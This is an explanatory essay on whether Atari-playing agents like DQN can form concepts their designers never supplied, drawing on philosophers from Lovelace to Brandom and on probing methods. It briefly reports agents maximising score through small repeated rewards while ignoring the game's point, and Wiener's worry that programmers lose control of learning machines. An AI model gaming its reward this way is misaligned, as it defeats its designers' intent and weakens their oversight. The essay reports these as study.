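# Whether reinforcement-learning agents can form concepts beyond their designers' vocabulary

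## What the programmers write and what the Atari agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its own settings to collect more reward. Researchers call this program an agent, without implying that it has wishes or a mind. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the value of a situation is the total future reward to expect from it. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, as perhaps the best-known early success.

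Programmers write an Atari agent in terms of states, actions and rewards, and describe its play in terms of balls, paddles and tunnels. Could the agent learn to represent its world in terms from neither list, and what would show that it had? Answering these questions first requires knowing what people put into the program and what training adds.

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is a convenient system for drawing that line because its makers at Google DeepMind published both a full description, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), and the source code, *DQN 3.0*. DQN is now an old system. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, covers later work up to 2020, when another system succeeded in 57 Atari games. But much of the later work started from DQN, and its parts are few enough to go through one by one.

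### What goes in

DQN plays games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software that made these games a standard test. The software runs a game cartridge on an emulator, passes joystick commands to the game and screen images to the agent, and tracks the score and whether the game has ended. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with 128 colours, and the joystick and its single button allow 18 actions.

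Before DQN, people usually designed by hand the features an Atari agent learned from. Bellemare and colleagues tried several sets of features. One set divided the screen into 16 by 14 tiles and recorded which of the 128 colours appeared in each tile, which makes 28,672 yes-or-no features. Another, DISCO, tried to pick out objects on the screen, sort them into classes and record their positions and velocities, so the notion of an object came from the programmers. DISCO did particularly poorly against the other learning methods.

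Mnih and colleagues supplied no such features. Their program takes each colour frame, reduces it to brightness values, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks it with the three frames before it. Four frames make it possible to work out which way something is moving, which a single frame would not show. The network's whole input is 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Besides the images, the learning program receives the change in score, a signal that marks the end of an episode (one stretch of play), and the number of available actions.

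Nobody tells DQN what its actions mean. The Farama Foundation's documentation for the current version of the environment lists four actions for Breakout, numbered 0 to 3, which are do nothing, fire, right and left. DQN has four unlabeled outputs for this game. Human readers of the documentation also learn that "Your goal is to destroy the brick wall" and that they have five lives. DQN gets no such explanation, and its input has no entry for ball, paddle, brick or enemy.

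In games with a life counter, Mnih and colleagues used the emulator's count of remaining lives to end a training episode whenever the agent lost one. They list the count among the prior knowledge in their set-up. It is not an input to the network, but it affects what the network learns, because the agent can earn no further reward in an episode that has ended. The training signal therefore reflects a human judgement that losing a life matters. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) recommended against ending episodes when a life is lost, partly because this uses game-specific information and partly because other work had found that it can lower an agent's performance.

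The aim of the game is missing too, except as far as the score reflects it, which it usually does, roughly. But Machado and colleagues point out that in some games an agent can maximise its score by circling through small rewards while ignoring what people would take to be the point. In Tennis, where the hand-designed agents could lose points more easily than win them, Bellemare and colleagues found that doing nothing beat every learner they tried.

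### The learning loop

The "Q" in the name stands for the action value: the total future reward to expect from taking a certain action in a certain situation and playing as well as possible afterwards. Written out, with $s$ for the situation (the state), $a$ for the action and $r$ for the reward at each step, it is

$$Q^*(s,a)=\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a,\ \pi\right]$$

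where $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathbb{E}$ means the expected amount, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Mnih and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99. DQN chooses an action on every fourth frame, or 15 times per second of play, so a point that lies 100 choices away, nearly seven seconds, counts for about 0.37 of a point now.

An agent that had the correct action values would need nothing else, since it could simply take the action with the highest one. It starts without them. Q-learning is a method for improving a bad estimate with the help of another estimate made one step later:

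$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the situation that followed, $\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ is the highest action value there, and $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate shifts toward the new value. Suppose the agent's estimate for moving left is 2. It moves left and receives a reward of 1, and the best action in the new situation has an estimated value of 3. With a discount of 0.99, the new value for moving left is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, which is 1.97 higher than the old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent raises its estimate by a tenth of that difference, from 2 to 2.197.

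With enough experience, corrections like this spread information about reward to earlier situations. The situation just before the agent scores a point gains value first, then the one before it, and so on, so nobody has to specify which earlier move deserved the credit.

If there were only a few situations, a program could keep the estimates in a table. Atari games have far too many possible screens for that, and a table would not help with a screen that had not come up before. DQN instead uses a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes the stacked images as input and outputs one estimated value for each action.

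The first three layers are convolutional, which means the network slides small filters across the whole image and computes how well the patch at each position matches each filter's pattern. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, and the next two each have 64 smaller filters, applied to the previous layer's output. A further layer of 512 units combines the results from all over the screen, and the output layer turns those 512 numbers into action values. For a game with four actions, the network has about 1.7 million weights, all random at the start.

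At the start of training, the agent chooses every action at random. Later it chooses one action in ten at random, so that it keeps trying actions it currently rates low, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. After each action, the program stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation as one record in the replay memory, which holds the latest million records.

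Every fourth action, the program draws 32 of these records at random and learns from them. Learning only from the latest frames would work badly, because successive frames are nearly identical and what the agent sees next depends on how it currently plays. Mnih and colleagues explain that if its best-rated action were moving left, it would soon be training almost entirely on situations from the left-hand side. Drawing at random from a long history gives it a more varied mix of situations.

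For each record the program works out the same error as in the example above. It then traces, by a procedure called backpropagation, how much each weight contributed to the estimate, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)-Q(s,a;\theta)\right]\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $\nabla_\theta Q$ for how a small change in each one would affect the estimate. The steps are much smaller than in the worked example. The released settings use a starting learning rate of 0.00025 and cap the error at 1, so an error of 1.97 would count as 1.

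The other new symbol, $\theta^-$, stands for the weights of the target network, a frozen copy of the main network that supplies the estimate for the next situation. Without this copy, a change that raised the value of one screen would often raise the value of the very similar screen that follows, which would raise the target again, and the estimates could keep rising. DQN refreshes the copy only every 10,000 steps. When Mnih and colleagues switched off the replay memory or the separate target network, scores fell.

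Correcting a weight changes the estimates for every screen whose computation uses it, whereas correcting a table entry changes only that entry. This difference matters a great deal for the question of concepts because what the network learns from one position spreads to similar ones, and the weights come to determine which positions count as similar.

### The scores

Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network on each of 49 games, using the same architecture and settings throughout and the equivalent of about 38 days of play per game. A network trained on one game could not play another well. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a professional games tester with about two hours of practice per game scores 100%, it scored above 75% on 29 games. It did worst on Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game that the researchers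 listed among those requiring longer-range planning.

Such scores are limited evidence of what is inside the network. In the original Arcade Learning Environment, every game starts in the same state and involves no chance, so an agent could do well by memorising one good sequence of button presses, as Machado and colleagues note. Mnih and colleagues varied the opening of each test game and replaced one action in twenty with a random one, which makes pure memorisation an unlikely explanation for DQN's results. But there are many other ways to play well, and not all of them require anything like a concept of a ball.

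### What people wrote and what training filled in

The programmers contribute more than the phrase "learning from pixels" suggests. They wrote the update rule and chose the discount, the size of the replay memory, and the number and shape of the layers. They tuned these settings by informal trial on five games, including Breakout and Space Invaders. They had the agent act on every fourth frame. They also made the program merge each frame with the one before, because the Atari hardware draws some objects only on alternate frames, and those objects would otherwise be missing from half the images.

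The programmers also clipped the reward. During training, every gain in score counts as 1 and every loss as −1, so the same learning rate can be used for games whose scores differ enormously. But the agent can't use the clipped reward to tell a large gain from a small one. If a game offers 10 points for one target and 200 for another, both count as 1, and any distinction the network draws between them must come from something else, such as what tends to happen next.

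Choosing a convolutional network builds in knowledge about images. The network applies the same filters across the whole image, which assumes that a pattern is worth detecting in the same way wherever it appears. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, set out to measure how much such assumptions contribute. They wrote simple fixed features that embody the main biases of DQN's network and fed them to a linear learner, which has no hidden layers. Machado and colleagues later reported that this approach matched DQN's performance in several games. Some of DQN's advantage over earlier methods therefore probably came from its designers' choice of architecture, and not only from what the network learned.

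Training changes only the weights. No one chooses any of the 1.7 million weights to make a filter respond to a ball. Yet the layers between input and output come to carry information about things like the ball, and the reason is easiest to see in a much smaller network.

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network was trained to output the right relative. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the input did not indicate anyone's nationality or age. The signals for a person then passed through a layer of only six units. After training on 100 of the 104 possible facts, one of the six mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation,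 and a third encoded their branch of the family. The network also answered correctly on the four facts left out of training.

Nobody programmed the network to have a generation unit. The unit arose because the error shrank when people of the same generation produced similar activity, since what the network learned about one of them then carried over to the others. When we say that a layer's activity represents something, we ordinarily mean that it carries information about the people or the game, and that later layers use this information to produce the output. Rumelhart and colleagues supplied the word "generation" afterwards, when they looked at the weights, which was easy because they had drawn the family trees themselves.

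In DQN the pressure comes from reward. The output layer computes each action value from the 512 numbers in the layer below as a weighted sum,

$$Q(s,a)=w_a\cdot h(s)+b_a$$

where $h(s)$ is the list of 512 numbers for the situation $s$, and $w_a$ and $b_a$ are the weights belonging to the action $a$. If two screens produce the same $h$, they must receive the same action values. Whenever reward shows that two similar-looking screens differ in what they lead to, training pushes their $h$ apart. It gives no direct push to register a difference that never affects the score, however obvious that difference is to a person watching. What the network ends up representing may therefore cut across what people notice on the screen, in both directions.

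### Three vocabularies

Talk of an agent going beyond its designers' language runs together at least three sets of words.

The code vocabulary consists of the terms the program is written in: state, action, reward, terminal, discount, loss. The game vocabulary consists of the words people use for what is on the screen, such as ball, paddle, brick and enemy. The released code for DQN contains almost none of the game vocabulary. "Ball", "paddle", "brick" and "enemy" do not appear, "life" appears once, in a comment that the computer ignores, and "breakout" appears only as an example file name. The game's own program must keep track of the ball somewhere in the console's 128 bytes of memory, but DQN has no access to that memory.

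The designers' metaphors are the borrowed terms researchers use to explain what an agent does. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), a post that announced DQN to the public, credits it with far-sighted strategies and compares its replay memory to the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory. The post also describes how DQN learned to "dig a tunnel" through the wall in Breakout. The code also contains metaphors. The agent's main function is called "perceive", and it clips the reward, stores a record, picks an action and runs the update. Even "reward" is a metaphor from psychology for a number between −1 and 1.

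In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics", and Mitchell (2021) argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that the field is still full of them. McDermott advised a researcher who had named a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed that it understood. The same exercise works on DQN. If "perceive" were changed to "G0034" and "reward" to "x7" throughout, the program would learn exactly as before, because the network is affected by the roles that quantities play in the arithmetic, not by their names.

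So an agent cannot outgrow the metaphors in any interesting sense, since it never had them. If its behaviour stops fitting a word like "wants" or "plans", that shows that people described it poorly, but does not yet show that the agent has a new concept.

On a weak reading, an agent can easily go beyond the vocabulary of the code. A unit whose activity tracked the ball's height would be enough, because no line of the code refers to that height. On a stricter reading, DQN never goes beyond it, because the update rule trains the outputs to estimate the action value, a quantity people defined in advance, whatever happens in the hidden layers. An agent that learned to predict a quantity nobody had defined would need a different kind of rule, and researchers have since used machines to search for such rules.

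DQN starts without the players' vocabulary for the game, so if it came to represent the ball, it would have learned a concept that players already have. That would be an achievement, but it would not take the agent beyond their vocabulary. To go beyond it, the network would have to draw a distinction among Breakout screens that players have no word for, and use it consistently across many positions to decide what to do.

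## Philosophical arguments for and against concepts the programmers did not supply

If a Breakout agent drew a useful distinction that no player has a word for, it would show that agents can form concepts their programmers did not supply. Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that this could not happen, or that nobody could recognise it if it did. Most wrote before anyone trained networks like DQN's, and some had only people in mind, so applying their arguments to an Atari agent takes some interpretation.

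### Whether a machine can originate anything

Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer, in the 1830s. Ada Lovelace wrote in a memoir that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Turing (1950) quotes the remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* and treats it as an objection to thinking machines. Applied to concepts, the argument is that a machine does only what people know how to order, and nobody can order a distinction they do not have, so no machine will draw a distinction that its programmers lacked.

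In reply, Turing agrees with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace was describing the machines she had evidence about, which left open what later ones might do. He adds that Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal computer. With enough storage and speed it could mimic any other digital computer, so if any of them can learn, it could have learned too. He answers the claim that a machine can never surprise us by saying that machines often surprise him, usually because he has calculated in a hurry. He thinks philosophers tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows at once everything that follows from it.

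Surprising output is poor evidence that a program has formed a new concept, because a program can be unpredictable without drawing any distinction worth naming. Turing, for example, set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a number they had not tried.

Turing gives a better reply in his discussion of learning machines. He proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expected that the machine's teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. Learning, he argued, changes only lesser rules that are temporarily valid, while the basic rules stay the same. This was his answer to the apparent paradox of a machine changing its rules when those rules are meant to describe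 everything it will ever do. DQN has this structure. Lovelace is right about its update rule, which never changes and which its makers knew how to order, but nobody knew how to order the weights.

Turing also noted that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of them. DQN's clipped reward has only three possible values, so each one carries at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits of information, and usually far less, because the score does not change at most moments in a game. The accompanying images carry far more, so most of the detail that the network learns about a game must come from them and not from the people who set the reward. Breakout's designers did put a ball in those images, so Lovelace could fairly count the ball as something that people supplied, but not a distinction that neither the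 game's designers nor its players had ever drawn.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) quotes a 1951 lecture in which Turing considered it cheating to arrange a machine's experiences so that its structure develops into a form the teacher already intended. He thought this "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine". The same restriction makes sense for concepts. If researchers pick training levels to instil a certain distinction, an agent that learns it does not answer Lovelace's objection.

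### The checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program in the 1950s that learned to play checkers. It looked some moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum,

$$\text{score}=w_1f_1+w_2f_2+\dots+w_{16}f_{16}$$

plus a fixed term for being ahead in pieces. Each $f$ measured some feature of the position. The program adjusted the weights by comparing its score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead from a later one, much as Q-learning corrects an estimate with the help of the next estimate. It also dropped terms that seemed unhelpful and took replacements from a reserve list. Samuel had written all 38 terms on the two lists. In an early series of 28 games, the program discarded 29 of them at one time or another, and at least 20 different terms took a turn with the largest weight.

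This program became the subject of a dispute in the journal *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless people have put it in. He argued that a learning program could clearly outplay its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, that the programmer therefore no longer had fully effective control of it, and that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations. Wiener granted that the program's stock of factors might be rigid, but he found originality in its tactics and in how it weighted the factors. He also granted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might understand it too late to stop it.

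Samuel replied that September. In the passages reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denies that a machine has a will and insists that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out which has not been put in. He says any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He did not change his mind. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) cites Wiener's statement from the 1950s that the danger of machines lies in human stupidity and not in any independent will, and judges that it still holds.

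Wiener and Samuel hardly disagreed about what Samuel's checkers program did, and neither credited it with inventing a term. Wiener wrote about foresight and control, while Samuel wrote about where a machine's purposes come from. Both could be right, because a program may play in ways its author can't foresee even if all its purposes derive from the author's.

Samuel was right that his own program had no concepts beyond those he supplied, because he had typed in the list of terms. The program could choose 16 terms out of 38 in about 22 billion ways, so it could easily arrive at a way of judging positions that nobody had considered. But every such way combined quantities that Samuel had defined. He wanted the program to generate its own terms but had found no satisfactory way to make it do so.

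The list of terms Arthur Samuel gave his checkers program did not match the players' vocabulary. He could not define some of the ideas that experts seemed to use. He had also found a few terms, more or less by accident, that had nothing to do with the usual checkers lore, including one that measured how far the pieces spread from a diagonal of the board. A concept that players lack can therefore still come from the programmer, and a complete account of novelty has to rule out that source as well.

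DQN has no list of terms, so Samuel's principle remains true of it only if "put in" covers whatever follows from the update rule and millions of screen images. In that sense, a human pupil's ideas also follow from what was put in, a brain and a lot of experience. Samuel anticipated this objection and wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines. His case therefore depends on a view about human beings, and evidence about what a network represents would not have changed his mind.

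### Whether learning can add concepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor had an argument that, if sound, covers Samuel's program, DQN and children alike. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) he reasons roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about which things fall under it and to test them on examples.
2. A learner can test only hypotheses that it can already represent.
3. The correct hypothesis about what falls under a concept already expresses that concept.

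It follows that a learner could express every concept before learning it, so learning never makes its system more expressive. To test the hypothesis that a concept means "green or triangular", the learner must already be able to think "green", "triangular" and "or". Fodor argued likewise that a creature that could only join whole sentences with "and", "or" and "not" could never learn what "all" means, because it could not state the hypothesis. He allowed that creatures may gain new concepts by growing up, or even from a blow to the head, but he did not count that as learning.

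Samuel's program is very nearly the learner Fodor describes, because it tried out terms from a list and kept those that did well. Samuel also added compound terms, each true when two simple terms had certain values. His 27 simple terms allowed 1,404 such compounds, all expressible from the start, and he included only a few of them.

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, rejects Fodor's conclusion. Her main example in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) is counting. She argues that infants start with two ways of representing number. One keeps track of up to three or four objects, and the other gives a rough sense of larger amounts. Neither can represent exactly seven. At about age two, children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" with little idea of what the words mean. Over the next year or more, they learn the meaning of "one", then "two", then "three". A child who has only got as far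 as "two" will hand over two toys when asked for two, but grab a handful when asked for five. Children then notice that each word in the list stands for one more object than the word before it, and they extend this to the other words. Carey calls the process bootstrapping. The recited words are placeholders that get their meaning later, and the child ends up with a concept that neither starting system could express.

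Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield had already criticised an earlier version of this account in *Giving the Boot to the Bootstrap* (2006). They point out that a child who has learned the first few number words has evidence that fits other rules too. For all the child knows, the numbers might start again after ten, as the hours on a clock do after twelve. To extend the pattern correctly, the child seems to need some idea of a sequence that never loops back, which is close to the concept that bootstrapping is supposed to explain. This is a gap in Carey's account, but it does not quite prove Fodor right, because something other than a stated hypothesis could favour the correct rule, such as a built-in tendency to extend patterns in simple ways. Bootstrapping is also at best a distant model for DQN, which learns no list of words.

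It matters more for DQN whether adjusting weights is hypothesis testing at all. Take a single unit with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. The unit outputs 1 whenever

$$x_1+x_2>b$$

With $b$ at 1.5 the unit computes "and", because the inputs exceed the threshold only when both are 1. With $b$ at 0.5 it computes "or". A training rule that lowers $b$ a little whenever the unit wrongly outputs 0 will take it from "and" to "or". The process involves only the current threshold and the direction in which to move it. Nothing in the unit or the rule ever represents the hypothesis "the answer is *or*" and compares it with the evidence. Fodor's first premise is therefore false of this process, unless "hypothesis" just means a setting of the weights.

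Fodor could answer that such a process isn't learning, just as acquiring a concept from a blow on the head isn't. But the effect of a blow on the head doesn't depend on evidence, whereas different examples would have produced a different threshold, and DQN's weights likewise depend on what earned reward. Fodor later moved some way toward this view in *LOT 2* (2008), where he suggested that people learn a stereotype from examples and that the brain then gets from the stereotype to the concept by some process other than inference.

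His conclusion is partly right, because training cannot take a network beyond the functions that its architecture allows. The small unit, for example, cannot compute "exclusive or" (one input or the other, but not both), whatever its threshold and input weights. Since training only changes the weights, DQN's network with random weights could in principle compute everything that the trained network computes, in the same sense that a typewriter can print every theorem that anyone will ever prove.

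A network may therefore be able to express distinctions that it has not yet come to use. Even a network with random weights produces different activity for different positions of the ball, because the images differ, but only training makes its outputs depend on those differences in a consistent and useful way. Fodor's limit also comes from the learner's own starting resources, not from the designers' vocabulary. The people who chose DQN's layers had no words for most of the functions that those layers can compute. So even if Fodor is right that learning never extends what a system could express, an agent could still come to use distinctions that its designers never thought of.

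### Whether anyone could recognise an alien concept

Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) gives a reason to doubt that people could tell if an agent had wholly alien concepts. Davidson takes having a conceptual scheme to go with having a language, so two schemes differ only where translation between the languages fails. He then considers a language that we could not translate at all. We might call it a language because its sentences fit the evidence. But Davidson argues that for sentences to fit all the possible evidence is just for them to be true, so the alien speakers would need a stock of largely true sentences that we cannot translate. Drawing on the logician Alfred Tarski, he argues that our grasp of truth depends on pairings such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", each of which contains a translation. Without any translation,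 we have no grounds for calling the alien sounds true, or even for calling them sentences.

Probably the best reply is Thomas Nagel's in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagines people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could never understand much of what other adults understand, but it would still exist. Ordinary adults could be in the same position relative to some other kind of mind. Nagel's reply shows that things we cannot recognise may exist, but it gives us no way to find them. If a network's activity had no connection with anything people can describe, it would look like noise to them, and no experiment could show otherwise.

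An Atari agent is much less alien than that. People can see the same screen, know what each joystick command does, and can read the score, so any failure of translation would be partial. Davidson treats partial failure separately. He argues that to interpret someone, we have to assume they are mostly right by our own standards, and that we can make sense of a disagreement only against that shared background. Even then, we can often explain the disagreement as a difference in either beliefs or concepts. In his example, a friend looks at a ketch and admires the "yawl". Both are two-masted sailing boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. The friend may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use the word differently from us, and we can't tell which from a single remark.

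The same doubt can arise about a network. Suppose that one pattern of activity in DQN appeared whenever the ball was close to the paddle, and also in a few positions where the ball was far away. One could call those few cases errors, or say that the network was tracking something other than closeness. But researchers can run thousands of further trials on a network, which they can't do with a single remark about a boat. If the trials showed that the agent scored better because it treated the odd positions like the others, it would be wrong to call those cases errors.

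A language can lack a word for a concept and still be able to express it. English speakers understood the German word "Schadenfreude" once someone had explained it to them. Similarly, a distinction that took a paragraph of English to explain would lie outside the players' vocabulary but still be translatable. Davidson's argument does not rule out such distinctions, and a new concept in Breakout would only need to be one of them.

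### Whether an agent without a language has a vocabulary

Richard Rorty built on Davidson's work to explain how vocabularies change. In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), he argues that giving someone a reason requires terms you both accept. A really new vocabulary contains terms the old one lacks, so nobody can argue their way from the old one to the new one. On his account, the change starts with a metaphor. Rorty follows Davidson in holding that a metaphor causes people to notice things and has no hidden second meaning. If enough people keep using the metaphor, it becomes an ordinary literal term.

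The philosopher Robert Brandom argues in *Vocabularies of Pragmatism* that people cannot have some goals until they have the vocabulary to state them. A carpenter knows what the job is before picking up a tool, but Galileo, in Rorty's example, could not say clearly what he was trying to do until he had developed the language for doing it. Brandom writes that no nineteenth-century physicist could have had the goal of finding out whether neutrinos have mass. People who speak an old vocabulary can appreciate progress towards goals they already share, as Aristotle would have been impressed by our tall buildings and explosions, but they cannot appreciate progress towards goals that can be stated only in the new vocabulary.

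By that standard, DQN achieves little, because its designers fixed the measure of success in advance. New distinctions in the network would only help it do better on that measure.

Brandom's account of Rorty suggests that an agent that speaks no language can't have a vocabulary at all. For Rorty, justification holds only between uses of a vocabulary, and everything else that affects what we say does so only as a cause. An update to DQN's weights is only a cause, since the network is given no reasons and could not weigh them.

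Rorty cannot object that the network's representations have a merely causal origin, because he thinks the same is true of new metaphors. He allows that a cosmic ray scrambling a few neurons might have produced some of the great ones. The network does lack other speakers who take up a new expression, apply it to fresh cases and correct each other's use of it. People could supply this shared use by coining a word for a distinction they had found in a machine, but the vocabulary would then be theirs, even though the distinction came from the machine. "Representation" is therefore a more accurate word than "concept" for what DQN has on its own.

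### Whether sorting is enough for a concept

Brandom also has a stricter view of concepts, on which DQN would lack even the concept of a ball. Sarkar (2018), in *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI*, begins from Brandom's comparison between a person who reports that something is red and a parrot trained to squawk "that's red" at red things. The parrot may sort colours just as reliably as the person. But according to Brandom's inferentialism, grasping a concept means knowing what follows from applying it, what would justify applying it and what it rules out. The parrot cannot conclude that a red thing is coloured, and it won't withdraw its squawk on learning that the room has red lighting, so it lacks the concept of red. DQN would seem to be in the same position if it had a unit that became active whenever the ball was on the left.

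Brandom describes the missing ability as taking part in a game of giving and asking for reasons. Players make claims and take on the consequences, while other players keep score and may challenge those claims. In Sarkar's example, someone who signs a job offer commits to turning up at nine. If the new employee also claims a travel allowance, the manager can reject the claim.

Sarkar argues that reinforcement learning could in principle play this game. He pairs each state with the action the agent's policy selects there, and links one pair to another if the first state can lead to the second. In Sarkar's view, these links have the same structure as the links between a claim and its consequences. Sarkar also adapts A3C, a method that trains many copies of an agent in parallel, each with an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values. In the adapted version, every participant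 can act in one exchange and judge in the next. Sarkar reports no experiments.

The comparison fails because one state can lead to another without one claim committing anybody to another. A stone rolling downhill passes through a series of states, but it has no commitments. The critic's output is a number that changes the actor's weights, and the actor has no way to defend its choice against that number. Commitments and entitlements separate the game from mere sorting, but Sarkar leaves them for others to design according to the application.

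A more promising reply to Brandom is that a network does more than sort its inputs. The parrot's squawk has no bearing on anything else the parrot does. In a network, the activity that tracks the ball can combine with the activity that tracks the paddle, so the same ball position can favour "left" or "right" depending on where the paddle is. What follows from the representation of the ball therefore depends on other conditions, and this is at least part of having an inferential role. Brandom would answer that these are still only causal relations, and that the network contains no subject who could be right or wrong about the ball.

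One of his own examples, in *Vocabularies of Pragmatism*, slightly qualifies this. A trainee learns to tell Toltec pottery fragments from Mayan ones by eye, before she knows that she is reliable. She can't justify her judgments, but an observer who knows her record can, and may properly say that she knows a piece is Toltec. Researchers could likewise treat a unit in DQN as a reliable indicator and justify its outputs themselves. But the observer needs the concept "Toltec" to do this. If a network drew a distinction that people had no concept for, observers would have to acquire the concept before they could justify the network's use of it.

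### What a label in the code can show

Much of this discussion borrows words from human psychology, and Drew McDermott thought that programmers were especially prone to taking such words literally. He advised them to rename "UNDERSTAND" as "G0034" and explained how the habit arises. Naming a routine after its purpose is good practice in ordinary programming, because the programmer knows what the purpose requires and can check that the routine achieves it. Nobody knows what understanding requires, so the name "UNDERSTAND" assumes what the program ought to demonstrate. McDermott preferred a name like NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. A researcher who used it would have to argue openly that finding intersections in a network of nodes is part of understanding.

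Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has extended the complaint to reinforcement learning. "Reward" sounds like something the agent wants, and "agent" suggests a will. Turner says the name is no evidence that a trained system pursues its reward, though he does not rule out that one could come to do so. In DQN, the reward is not among the network's inputs.

Some labels are justified, such as "action values" for DQN's outputs. Anyone can check how well this label fits by letting the agent keep playing and adding up the rewards it collects. "Value" passes McDermott's test here because it has a definition to compare the outputs with, while "perceive" fails the test.

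McDermott's warning is only a limited argument against machine concepts. The names in a program's code do not show which concepts it has, so the absence of "ball" from DQN's code leaves open whether the trained network represents the ball. The warning also applies to names that people add after training. A researcher who labels a unit the "ball detector" after looking at a dozen images makes the same mistake as McDermott's programmer.

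### What would count as a counterexample

Specific evidence could refute each of the two arguments for novelty. Wiener would be wrong if programmers could always predict how their learning programs would play, or follow the play in time to intervene. Carey would be wrong if children could represent exactly seven before they learned to count. The sceptics set very different requirements, and a discovery inside an Atari network could meet only some of them.

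| Position | What would count against it | Could DQN provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelace: machines originate nothing | A distinction that the agent uses, that nobody knew how to specify, and that nobody arranged the training to produce | Yes |
| Samuel: a machine's intentions all derive from its programmer's | A purpose that does not follow from the programmer's instructions | No, because a new concept would still serve the score |
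| Fodor: learning adds no expressive power | A learner that comes, through evidence, to compute something its original architecture could not | No, because its layers never change |
| Davidson: nobody could recognise a wholly untranslatable scheme | Good reason to call a set of sentences true without being able to translate any of them | No, because it has no sentences |
| Rorty: new vocabularies do not come from argument | A new vocabulary that people reached by reasoning entirely in the old one | No, because it does not argue |
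| Brandom: sorting is not grasping a concept | A sorter that grasps a concept without being able to give reasons or answer challenges | No, because Brandom would describe whatever it did as sorting |
| McDermott and Turner: a label is not evidence | A case where changing a name, and nothing else, changed what the program could do | No, but it could earn a label through what it does |

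## What would count as evidence

Claiming that a unit stands for something no player has ever named takes more evidence than calling it a "ball detector". Six questions cover most of what we would want to know. To decide whether the agent has a concept at all, we would ask whether the distinction is present in the network, whether the network uses it, and whether it holds in changed situations. To decide whether the concept is new to people, we would ask whether the designers lacked it, whether a few existing words can express it, and whether another learner can acquire it and do better.

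### Is the distinction present in the network?

The usual tool is a probe, a small model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. To look for the ball in DQN, they would save the 512 numbers from its last hidden layer on thousands of screens, note the ball's column on each one, and train the probe to get from the numbers to the column. DQN's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes one weighted sum for each possible answer $k$ and picks the answer with the highest:

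$$\text{answer}=\arg\max_k\,(w_k\cdot h+b_k)$$

High accuracy on fresh screens shows that the layer carries the information in an easily readable form, but not that training put it there. The ball is already in the images, so a powerful enough probe could find it in the raw pixels without DQN. Researchers run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, and sometimes also check whether the probe can learn arbitrary labels equally well. Only the margin over these controls is evidence of what training added.

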